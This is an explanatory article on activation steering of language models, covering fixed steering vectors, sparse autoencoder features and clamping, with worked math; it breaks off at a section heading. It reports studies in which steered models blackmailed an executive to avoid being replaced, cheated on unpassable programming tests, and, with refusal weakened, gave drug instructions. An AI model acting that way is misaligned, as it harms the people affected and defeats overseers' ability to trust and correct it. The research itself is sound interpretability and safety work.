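# Steering language models through sparse autoencoder features and token-by-token interventions, compared with fixed steering vectors

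## Editing a model's activations while it writes

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its weights or the prompt. Researchers have used it to make models more or less cheerful, toxic, truthful or likely to refuse a request. The two familiar alternatives are prompting, in which the user asks for the behaviour in words, and fine-tuning, which retrains the weights. The oldest form of steering adds one fixed vector at every token. Newer forms edit features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network, has extracted from the model, or use a rule to determine at each token whether to intervene and how strongly.

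### How an edit travels through the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, such as the most probable, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Each run of the model, which yields one new token, is called a decoding step.

Most current language models are transformers, stacks of layers through which every token carries a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This running vector is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is an activation. Each layer reads the vector and adds to it twice. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the update for token $t$ at layer $\ell$ as

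$$\tilde h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_1^{(\ell)},\dots,h_t^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_t^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde h_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde h_t^{(\ell)}\big).$$

Attn stands for attention, which gathers information from the token itself and those before it. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small network that processes one token at a time. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the latest token's activation into next-token probabilities. Since layers only add to the stream, a vector inserted at layer 12 remains in the sum that every later layer takes as input, unless one of them adds the opposite vector.

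A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of two sentences that begin "The bar", one saying that the bar closes at 4 and the other that it is made of metal. The model's activations at "bar" are the same in both, because later tokens cannot affect them. An edit therefore never changes what the model computed at earlier tokens, and the model need not recompute those tokens at every step. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value from every activation. The match between the current token's query and an earlier token's key sets how much weight the earlier token gets, and the attention output is the weighted average of the values. The model therefore stores the keys and values of past tokens in a key-value cache and looks them up at each decoding step.

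*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways an edit at one token affects what the model writes. The edit carries through the remaining layers and shifts the probabilities of the next token. It also affects later tokens, because the higher layers compute their keys and values from the edited activation, and the model reads these from the cache when it processes those tokens. When edits are repeated at every step, their effects accumulate. Belitsky and colleagues say this makes steering sensitive to its settings, and propose editing the cache once, after the prompt, instead. An edit can also change which token the model outputs, and the model then continues from text that includes that token.

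Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, separated the effect of the cache from that of the text in one small case. They asked Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion weights, to pick an integer from 1 to 30, and it answered 17. They then raised the activation of a single neuron in layer 29 at the last token before the answer, and removed the edit before the model processed the next token. The model again wrote 1 first, but followed it with 5 instead of 7. The text before the second digit was the same in both runs, so only the cached keys and values of layers 30 to 35 at the edited position could carry the difference. When Huang and Liu swapped these entries between the runs, each run continued exactly as the other had. Swapping only the entries of layers 32 and 33 shifted the balance between 7 and 5 by about 68% of the full difference.

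They chose this prompt because of its result. Of eighteen prompts, it was the closest to a tie between 17 and 15, and the only one where any edit they measured changed the favoured answer. On a further prompt, where 17 led by a wide margin, a slightly stronger edit to the same neuron shifted the probabilities, but the answer stayed 17. The experiment shows that a past edit can act through the cache without leaving a trace in the text. It does not measure how often such an edit changes what a reader sees.

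### Directions and concepts

Adding a vector to steer a behaviour presupposes that some vector corresponds to the behaviour. The linear representation hypothesis supplies that premise: concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write an activation as a sum

$$h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

in which $W_i$ is the direction of concept $i$ and $x_i$ is how strongly that concept is present. The best-known early evidence came from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

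*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that a network represents every concept it uses as a linear direction, from a weak version, that it represents some concepts this way. The strong version is almost certainly false, and the survey lists concepts that have other shapes. For example, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle. The weak version has many supporting cases, including sentiment, refusal and grammatical number, but it is hard to refute, and success with one concept in one model doesn't show that the same will hold for another. How a concept is defined also matters. In a model trained on move records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers for whether a stone was black or white were only 62 to 75% accurate, while classifiers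 for "my stone" versus "your stone" reached 99%.

Steering depends on a causal property: adding a vector to a model's activations changes a concept in the output. Theorists have derived this property, along with the property that a concept can be read linearly from the activations. But, as Lee and colleagues point out, these proofs cover only the last layer, whereas steering for sentiment and against toxicity works best in the middle layers. The case for steering in the middle layers is experimental.

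Reading a concept from a model's activations is also a different operation from writing it into them. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects. A steering vector is a displacement within the activation space. A linear probe, the simplest kind of classifier on activations, is a function that maps an activation to a number. Both are stored as lists of numbers of the same length, so it is easy to treat one as the other.

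A probe that detects a feature perfectly can be a poor steering vector. Consider a two-dimensional example, similar to one in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026), where the direction of "cat" is $(1,0)$ and that of "happy" is $(1,1)$. The probe $(1,-1)$ reads "cat" without any contribution from "happy", because its dot product with the first direction is 1 and with the second is 0. But since $(1,-1) = 2\,(1,0) - (1,1)$, adding the probe as a steering vector raises "cat" by two units and lowers "happy" by one.

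The superposition hypothesis predicts overlap like that between "cat" and "happy" in this example, but on a large scale. It holds that a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a toy network that had to store five input properties in two dimensions. When the properties were usually present together, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. The properties then interfered with each other, so one active property looked like faint activity in its neighbours. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

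Suppose that at most $k$ of $m$ concepts are active at once. If any decoding method is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(m/k)$ is enough to store them all. Garg and colleagues prove that if linear probes must read every concept to within a fixed error, about $k^2\log m$ dimensions are enough, and no arrangement needs far fewer. The requirement for linear probes therefore grows roughly with the square of $k$, but in both cases the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, provided that few are active together. Because of superposition, steering along one direction will usually disturb others slightly, and the disturbance grows with the size of the push.

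### A general formula for the edit

Most steering methods fit one equation. At a chosen layer, replace the activation $h_t$ of token $t$ with

$$h'_t = h_t + g_t\, a_t\, v_t .$$

Here $v_t$ is the steering direction, $a_t$ is the strength, and $g_t$ is a gate that is 1 where the edit applies and 0 elsewhere.

Suppose a model writing a hotel review has written "The room was small" and would continue "and dark". Someone who wants a cheerful review edits the activation at layer 12. At the current decoding step, $h_t$ is the layer-12 activation of the token "small", and $v_t$ points from activations typical of gloomy text towards those typical of cheerful text. If $v_t$ has length one, $a_t = 4$ moves the activation four units in that direction. With the gate at 1, the higher layers receive the shifted activation, and the model may now continue "but cosy". The edit doesn't change "small", because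 the model has already written it.

Static steering adds four units of the same vector at "The", "room", "was", "small" and every other token. Adaptive steering varies at least one of the gate, the strength and the direction. The gate might open only at activations that indicate gloom, and so stay closed until "small". The strength might be large at "The" and fade afterwards. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), a small probe computes the strength from each token's activation, and one global coefficient scales it. The direction could change from cheerfulness in the description to politeness in the closing line. The gate is mathematically redundant, since a strength of zero has the same effect as a closed gate, but it has its own symbol because a method can use one rule for whether to act and another for how much.

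The equation also covers directional ablation, which removes the part of the activation that lies along a unit vector $v$, because this is the same as adding $v$ with strength $-(h_t \cdot v)$. Zhu and Zhu note that several adaptive methods take this form, with a coefficient that depends on the activation. COAST, which rotates the activation to a chosen angle with the concept direction without changing the activation's length, fits the equation only if $v_t$ may also depend on the activation. The equation does not cover edits to the cache, because they change stored keys and values but leave the past token's residual stream unchanged.

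### Which direction, and when

The formula separates two choices that are often described as one. The first is where the direction $v_t$ comes from. It can be computed from contrasting examples. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), for instance, tests a difference-in-means vector, which is the mean activation on texts that show a behaviour minus the mean on texts that do not. The direction can also come from an SAE, which learns a large dictionary of vectors without labelled examples. Each entry, or feature, has an encoder that measures how active it is and a decoder vector that adds it to the activation. The second choice is whether the gate, strength and direction stay constant or change during generation.

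Researchers have tried every combination of the two. Wu and colleagues add their difference-in-means vector with a constant strength. Zhu and Zhu make their vectors the same way but add them only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and a few after it. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (Goyal, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) tests SAE steering as a way to make GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B less toxic, by subtracting the decoder vectors of features that respond to profane and insulting language. One version subtracts a vector at every token. Another subtracts it only at tokens where the feature's encoder activation exceeds a tenth of the highest activation observed.

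| Source of the direction | Gate, strength and direction constant | At least one of them changes |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting examples | Difference-in-means vector added at every token (Wu and colleagues) | Difference-in-means vector added only at the last prompt token or a short span from there (Zhu and Zhu) |
| SAE feature | Decoder vector of a toxicity feature subtracted at every token (Goyal and colleagues) | Decoder vector subtracted only where the feature's reading passes a threshold (Goyal and colleagues) |

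"Feature-level" and "during generation" are thus independent descriptions. An SAE feature's decoder vector is a fixed steering vector when it is added at every token with the same strength, and the model's later layers process it the same way regardless of its origin. A difference-in-means vector can also be applied through a gate of any complexity. If a gated SAE method beats a constant difference-in-means vector, the gain may therefore come from the better direction or from the better timing. Only a comparison within one row or one column of the table can separate the two explanations.

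Clamping, a common way to edit SAE features, shows that the line between the columns can be thin. Jørgensen and Hansen set a feature to a chosen value $c$ at every token and preserve the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Writing $z_t$ for the feature's activation before the edit and $d$ for its decoder vector, their procedure reduces to

$$h'_t = h_t + (c - z_t)\,d .$$

Clamping a feature to a fixed value $c$ is, strictly speaking, adaptive, because the strength of the edit, $c - z_t$, depends on the feature's activation $z_t$ at each token. But a sparse feature is inactive at most tokens, and wherever $z_t = 0$ the edit adds exactly $c$ times the decoder vector, as static steering would.

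## Fixed steering vectors

Researchers compute a fixed steering vector before the model writes anything, usually by comparing the model's activations on texts that show a behaviour with those on texts that do not.

### A single pair of prompts

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced Activation Addition, the fixed-vector method that needs the least data. It uses two prompts, one for the wanted property and one for its opposite, such as "Love" and "Hate". The method pads the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens, runs the model on each, records the activations at one layer and subtracts the second set from the first. It then multiplies the difference by a coefficient and adds it to the activations at the start of the user's prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unedited model continued with an insult, while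 the model steered with the love vector continued with a declaration of love.

Activation Addition fixes the direction and strength in advance, but the gate in the general formula is open only at the first few tokens. The edit still affects the whole output through the key-value cache. Because the gate is open only at those tokens, Activation Addition is a precursor to static steering but not strictly an example of it.

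Turner and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, using the prompt "weddings" and a blank prompt. They tried the vector at every layer. It worked best at layer 6, where more than 90% of the model's continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. The steered model also assigned higher probability to sentences from web pages about weddings, and predicted sentences from other pages about as well as before.

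Two prompts rarely differ in only one respect. "Love" and "Hate" have opposite sentiments, but they also begin with different letters and appear in different stock phrases. Subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's keeps all these differences in the steering vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, report that the single-pair method works inconsistently across behaviours and is sensitive to the choice of prompts.

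### The mean over many pairs

Contrastive Activation Addition, the method of Panickssery and colleagues, averages over hundreds of pairs. Each pair consists of the same two-option question with a different answer letter at the end. For corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let its developers change it, one question asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The positive version ends with the letter for yes and the negative version with the letter for no. Writing $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ for the activations at the two letters, the steering vector is

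$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right).$$

The question is the same in both versions, so its contribution mostly cancels in the difference. If the wanted answer is (A) about half the time, the effect of the answer letter mostly cancels too.

For example, suppose a model has two-dimensional activations and a researcher has two pairs of hotel reviews. In the first pair, the cheerful review gives the activation $(4,5)$ and the gloomy one gives $(1,3)$. In the second, they give $(6,7)$ and $(3,1)$. The differences are $(3,2)$ and $(3,6)$, and their mean is $v = (3,4)$. Subtracting the gloomy mean, $(2,2)$, from the cheerful mean, $(5,6)$, gives the same vector. If the model's activation is $(2,3)$ while it writes a new review, adding $v$ at strength 1 moves it to $(5,7)$, and at strength 0.5 to $(3.5,5)$.

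Many researchers first divide the vector by its length, as *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) does for every method it uses. Here the length is 5, so the vector becomes $(0.6,0.8)$ and needs strength 5 to have the effect it had at strength 1. Strengths from two papers are comparable only if both scale their vectors in the same way.

Panickssery and colleagues add their vector at every token after the user's prompt. They tested seven behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy, in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. To choose a layer, they tried every layer on 50 held-out questions per behaviour. The effect peaked at nearly the same depth for every behaviour, around layer 13 in the smaller model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the larger one. Plots of the activations partly explain why earlier layers work less well. In the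 early layers of the smaller model, activations separate only by answer letter. For refusal, the activations for refusing and complying answers separate suddenly at layer 10, so a mean difference taken before that layer captures little of the behaviour.

### Directions from probes and from training

The steering direction can also come from a classifier. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Inference-Time Intervention* to make models more truthful. They worked on attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, which gather information separately and each add their own output to the residual stream. For every head in LLaMA-7B, they trained a linear probe to distinguish true from false answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best was 83.3% accurate. Li and colleagues then edited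 only the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 in their main setting.

Li and colleagues compared several directions for the edit, each at its own best strength, by the share of answers that were both true and informative. This share was 30.5% without an edit, 31.2% with random directions, 34.8% with the probe's own weights as the direction, and 42.3% with the difference between the mean activations for true and false answers. The probes identified good places to intervene, but the mean difference was the better direction there, which shows that a direction that detects a concept well is not always the best one for steering. Li and colleagues therefore used the mean difference in their other experiments. The standard form of Inference-Time Intervention uses the probes only to select heads, although people often describe it as steering along probe directions.

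Inference-Time Intervention adds a fixed vector to the output of each attention head it steers. This vector is the direction chosen for that head, multiplied by a global coefficient and by the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction. A fixed matrix maps each head's output into the residual stream, so the additions in one layer sum to a single constant vector. The method is therefore equivalent to applying fixed steering vectors at several layers.

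Researchers compute mean differences and probes from recorded activations, and learn only afterwards how adding them changes the text. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1 (rank-one representation fine-tuning), which instead trains a vector for its effect on the model's output. They freeze the model's weights and use gradient descent to adjust the vector so that adding it to the activations raises the probability of example responses that contain the concept. "Rank-one" means that the edit moves activations along a single direction.

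The same vector is also used to detect the concept. Its dot product with a token's activation, with negative values set to zero, measures how strongly the concept is present at that token. During training, the average of the highest readings sets the steering strength, and a penalty drives the remaining readings towards zero. Once trained, the vector can be added like any other steering vector. ReFT-r1 needs example responses as well as labels, and training it requires backpropagating through the model, which computing a mean difference does not.

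### Concept vectors from Recursive Feature Machines

A Recursive Feature Machine extracts a direction from a classifier that need not be linear. The input is a set of activations $h_1,\dots,h_n$ with labels that record whether each prompt contains the concept. The first step fits a predictor $f$ by kernel ridge regression, which estimates the label of a new activation from the labels of similar ones. The gradient $\nabla f(h_i)$ is the direction in which the predicted label rises fastest from $h_i$. The second step combines these gradients into a matrix, the average gradient outer product:

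$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f(h_i)\,\nabla f(h_i)^{\top}.$$

The next round refits the predictor using a similarity measure based on $M$, which gives more weight to differences along directions that affect the label. After several rounds, the steering vector is the top eigenvector of $M$ for the best predictor, which is the direction along which the prediction changes most. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so researchers choose the sign that makes it correlate positively with the labels.

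If $f$ were linear with weights $w$, its gradient would be $w$ everywhere, $M$ would equal $ww^{\top}$, and the top eigenvector would be the linear probe's direction. The method can therefore differ from a linear probe only to the extent that $f$ is nonlinear. Either way, it produces one fixed vector. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) treats the Recursive Feature Machine as one of five interchangeable extraction methods, alongside difference in means, principal component analysis, linear regression and logistic regression.

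*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), by Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, published in *Science* in February 2026, is the largest published use of fixed steering vectors. The researchers extracted vectors for 512 concepts in five classes, including fears, moods and locations, from open models such as Llama and DeepSeek. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, each concept took fewer than 500 training samples and less than a minute on one A100 graphics processor. The vectors also worked in languages other than English, including Chinese and Hindi, and the researchers could combine several concepts in one edit.

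Steering had both useful and dangerous effects. It improved the translation of Python code into C++. But weakening the concept of refusal led one model to give instructions for using cocaine, and other vectors made models endorse conspiracy theories about vaccines and the shape of the Earth. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* also reports that newer, larger models were more steerable. This is encouraging for a method that began with small, older models, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale because the newer models also differ in training. The researchers could not test closed commercial models because steering requires access to the activations.

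### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic has that access to its own models. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted vectors for 171 emotion words from Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they had the model write 1,200 short stories, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the mean over all emotions. Each vector therefore contrasts one emotion with the rest, without using a matched opposite for each text.

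They then removed variation unrelated to emotion from the emotion vectors. To do this, they ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the main directions along which its activations varied, enough to cover half of the variance, and removed those directions from the vectors. They report steering strength as a fraction of the average length of the activations at the layer, so a strength of 0.05 means adding a vector 5% as long as the average activation.

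In one test, the model chose between pairs of 64 activities, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector at the tokens describing an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the more strongly a vector's readings had correlated with the model's preferences before steering, the more steering with that vector shifted those preferences (correlation of 0.85). This suggests that, for these emotions at least, the same vector can be used both to measure a concept and to steer the model with it.

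The best-known result comes from a blackmail test in which the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns that another system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at strength 0.05 raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting the "calm" vector raised it to 66%. Adding "calm" or subtracting "desperate" lowered it to 0%. Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail, so neither negative mood in general nor steering with just any vector explains the increase.

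Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 for this test, because the final version recognised the scenario as an evaluation so readily that it did not blackmail anyone. The percentages therefore measure the vectors' effect on that snapshot in one constructed scenario, and are not estimates of how often the released model would blackmail someone.

Stronger steering did not always have a larger effect. Blackmail peaked when the researchers added the "angry" vector at a strength of about 0.025, and declined at higher strengths. At 0.1, the model exposed the affair to the whole company, as it often did when they strongly subtracted the "calm" vector. The graders did not count this as blackmail, so the blackmail rate can fall while the model's behaviour gets worse.

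The researchers also gave the model seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. It cheated about 5% of the time with the "desperate" vector at strength −0.1 and about 70% of the time at +0.1. In the example transcript with "desperate" added, the model cheated without expressing desperation, so checking only for emotional language would have missed the vector's effect. Subtracting "calm" instead left capitalised outbursts in the model's reasoning.

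### The case for a fixed vector

The strongest argument for fixed vectors is that they need little data or computation. Activation Addition can work from two prompts, and Li and colleagues found usable attention heads and directions with as few as 40 examples. Panickssery and colleagues produced a vector for a 7-billion-weight model in under five minutes on one graphics processor. Fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two processors and needed more memory to compute gradients. Fixed vectors also do not require a sparse autoencoder, so a researcher can steer an open model on the day it is released, towards a concept nobody has looked for in it before.

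Steering adds even less computation during generation. An activation in GPT-2-XL has 1,600 numbers, so steering one layer takes 1,600 additions per token, while the model multiplies by roughly 1.5 billion weights. Even these additions can be avoided, because adding a constant vector at every token has the same effect as changing a layer's bias, a constant the layer already adds to its output. Li and colleagues wrote their vector into the biases and released an edited Llama 2 that needs no steering code. An edit that depends on the current activation generally cannot be stored this way.

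Fixed vectors are also simple to study because a researcher has only one direction to inspect and one coefficient to adjust. The researcher can check whether a vector represents a behaviour by adding it and then subtracting it, which should shift the behaviour in opposite directions.

### One vector, many inputs

Some vectors fail that check. In Llama 2 13B Chat, Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability of the multiple-choice answer that matched each behaviour. For corrigibility, it was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, it was 0.63 without steering, 0.60 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted, so both adding and subtracting the vector made the sycophantic answer less likely. In free-form answers, however, GPT-4's ratings of all seven behaviours rose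 and fell as intended, so the multiple-choice format may explain part of the failure.

A steering vector that has the intended effect on average can still have the opposite effect on some inputs. In 2024 Tan and colleagues tested contrastive vectors in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 14B Chat. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarises their results as showing that the effect varied greatly between inputs and was the opposite of the intended one for a significant portion of them. How well a behaviour could be steered in one model correlated strongly with how well it could be steered in the other, so the variation depends more on the behaviour and its data set than on the model.

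Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors on changed prompts, adding instructions that supported or opposed the behaviour. The effects were consistently smaller than under the original prompts. The vectors transferred best where the model already tended towards the behaviour without steering. This makes them less useful when the model would otherwise do something else, which is when users most want to steer it.

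Part of the variation in steering results comes from a bias towards particular answer tokens. A model may be more likely to answer "A" than "B", or "Yes" than "No", regardless of the question, and Tan and colleagues found that this influenced the results even when the training data were balanced. This bias mainly affects tests with fixed answer options, so it cannot explain all the variation a user would see in ordinary text.

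Another explanation concerns where each activation starts. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that a fixed push ignores how much of the behaviour is already present. In the hotel example, the average gloomy activation has a component of 2.8 along the unit vector $(0.6,0.8)$, and the average cheerful one has 7.8. Adding 5 moves the gloomy activation exactly to the cheerful average. It also moves an activation that was already at 7.8 to 12.8, beyond anything in the examples. A remedy is to replace the component instead of adding to it. For a unit vector $u$ and a target value $c$, the edit

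$$h' = h + (c - h\cdot u)\,u$$

brings every activation to the same value along $u$. Like clamping an SAE feature, this is already a form of adaptive steering.

Setting the component precisely does not help if the direction is wrong for the input. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested vectors built from seven types of prompt. All seven types had a positive effect on average, but the effect varied widely and was often reversed on individual samples. No type was clearly better than the others, although the vectors they produced for the same behaviour often pointed in different directions. Changing the prompt format is therefore unlikely to make steering vectors reliable.

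Agreement among the training pairs was a better guide. Braun and colleagues measured it by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. In the hotel example, the differences $(3,2)$ and $(3,6)$ have a similarity of 0.87. If they were $(8,-1)$ and $(-2,9)$, their mean would still be $(3,4)$, but their similarity would be −0.34. Both data sets give the same steering vector, but it resembles each pair's difference between cheerful and gloomy only in the first. Braun and colleagues found that steering works better when the training differences agree and when the positive and negative activations are well separated. They conclude that steering becomes unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour.

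Collecting more examples of the same kind would not solve this problem, because it makes the average more precise without making the pairs agree. Using a different layer might solve it. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) labels some categories of behaviour "unsteerable", but its main experiments used only layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, and it notes that other behaviours may be represented at other depths. Researchers can measure agreement and separation at every layer from the training activations alone, so they can reject a doubtful vector before generating any text with it.

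## Sparse autoencoder features and the ways to edit them

Researchers must choose a behaviour and collect texts that show it before they can compute a fixed vector from contrasting examples. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), they first train a dictionary of features and then work out what each feature stands for. The SAE also measures how active each feature is at each token, which makes several new kinds of edit possible.

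### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE is a network with two layers. The first, the encoder, turns an activation $h$ into a long list of readings, one for each feature. The second, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation from those readings:

$$z_i(h) = \sigma(e_i\cdot h + b_i), \qquad \hat h = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i z_i(h)\,d_i .$$

Here $e_i$ is the encoder vector of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its decoder vector, and $b_i$ and $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are learned constants. The function $\sigma$ sets most readings to zero. The rebuilt activation $\hat h$ is called the reconstruction. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, gives the number of features as the width of the residual stream times an expansion factor. For a model with a width of 4,096, an expansion factor of 16 gives 65,536 features.

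Training balances two goals, accurate reconstruction and few active features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, minimised the average over many activations of

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i(h)\,\|d_i\| .$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by $\lambda$. Without the factor $\|d_i\|$, the SAE could halve every reading and double every decoder vector, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged and halve the penalty. Because of this factor, Templeton and colleagues measure a feature's activity by $z_i\|d_i\|$. The examples below use decoder vectors of length one, so a feature's activity is $z_i$.

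SAEs differ mainly in the function $\sigma$. The encoder computes $u_i = e_i\cdot h + b_i$ for each feature before applying $\sigma$. For example, four features might have $u_i$ values of 5, 1, 0.5 and −2.

| Variant | Reading of feature $i$ | What limits the active features | Readings in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $u_i$ if it is positive, otherwise 0 | A penalty on the sum of the readings | 5, 1, 0.5, 0 |
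| JumpReLU | $u_i$ if it reaches a learned threshold, otherwise 0 | A penalty on the number of active features | 5, 1, 0, 0 (every threshold at 0.8) |
| TopK | $u_i$ if it is among the $k$ largest, otherwise 0 | The choice of $k$ | 5, 0, 0, 0 ($k=1$) |

Templeton and colleagues used ReLU SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen worked with Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. A penalty on the sum of the readings grows with their strength as well as their number, so training pulls them below the values that would reconstruct the activation best. A penalty on the number of nonzero readings avoids this. A TopK SAE needs no penalty, but it allows the same number of features for simple and complicated tokens.

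The encoder and decoder vectors of a feature usually differ, for the same reason that a good probe can be a poor steering vector. Suppose two features have the decoder vectors $d_1=(1,0)$ and $d_2=(0.6,0.8)$. An activation with 4 units of the first and 5 of the second is then $h=(7,4)$. The encoder vectors $(1,-0.75)$ and $(0,1.25)$ recover 4 and 5 exactly, while dot products with the decoder vectors give 7 and 7.4 because each includes part of the other feature. Encoder vectors contain corrections for other features, and Jørgensen and Hansen treat the decoder vectors, rather than the encoder vectors, as the learned representations.

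### Four ways to edit a feature

The simplest edit adds the decoder vector of a feature $f$ at a chosen strength $s$:

$$h' = h + s\,d_f .$$

This requires neither the encoder nor the rest of the dictionary.

The formula given earlier for clamping a feature to a value $c$ follows from the way Templeton and colleagues carry out the edit. They split the activation into the reconstruction and the remaining error, $h=\hat h+\varepsilon$. They overwrite the reading of feature $f$, decode the edited list of readings, and add $\varepsilon$ back unchanged. Since only one term of the decoder's sum has changed, the edited reconstruction is

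$$\hat h' = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i\neq f} z_i(h)\,d_i + c\,d_f = \hat h + \big(c-z_f(h)\big)\,d_f ,$$

and adding the error gives

$$h' = \hat h' + \varepsilon = h + \big(c - z_f(h)\big)\,d_f .$$

The error cancels because $\hat h$ and $\varepsilon$ sum to the original activation. The other features and the constant $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ cancel too. The edit uses only the clamped feature's original value and its decoder vector from the SAE, so an SAE that reconstructs the rest of the activation badly can still give a usable clamp. The derivation holds for ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, and clamping several features adds one such term for each.

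A third edit multiplies the reading by a factor $\gamma$, which changes the activation by $(\gamma-1)\,z_f(h)\,d_f$. A factor of 2 doubles the feature's contribution, and a factor of 0 removes it, which is the same as clamping the feature to zero. Scaling does nothing where the feature is inactive, so it can exaggerate or remove a concept already present in the activations but can't introduce a new one.

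The following table shows how far each edit pushes the activation along $d_f$ when the feature's reading is 0, 4 or 12.

| Edit | Reading 0 | Reading 4 | Reading 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 10 units | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Clamp to 10 | +10 | +6 | −2 |
| Double | 0 | +4 | +12 |
| Set to zero | 0 | −4 | −12 |

Suppose a feature has activations of 0, 4 and 12 before editing. Adding 10 raises them to 10, 14 and 22, while clamping sets each one to 10. A clamp meant to strengthen the feature therefore weakens it where its activation was already 12.

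However, clamping sets the feature value passed to the decoder, and the encoder may compute a different value from the edited activation. Suppose the encoder computes $u_f=-3$ for an inactive feature. ReLU turns this into 0, so clamping the feature to 10 adds $10d_f$ to the activation. If the dot product of $e_f$ and $d_f$ is 1, the encoder now computes $-3+10=7$ instead of 10.

A researcher can also scale many features together, as *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) does in models that process images. The method multiplies all the active features of a TopK SAE by the same factor $\gamma$, decodes them, and subtracts the original reconstruction. The decoder bias cancels, leaving $(\gamma-1)\sum_i z_i d_i$, which the method then multiplies by a second coefficient. The resulting direction differs from image to image because it depends on which features are active, and nobody has to choose features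 or label examples.

The fourth edit replaces the activation by its edited reconstruction and discards the error:

$$h' = \hat h' = h + \big(c-z_f(h)\big)\,d_f - \varepsilon .$$

Replacing the activations with the SAE's edited reconstruction is slightly simpler than clamping, but it also removes everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, at every token, even where the feature already has the wanted value. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. With an SAE at that lower limit, replacement would remove about a third of the variance before any steering. Comparing steered and unsteered text would then measure the feature's effect together with the damage from the missing part.

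### Why editing one feature disturbs others

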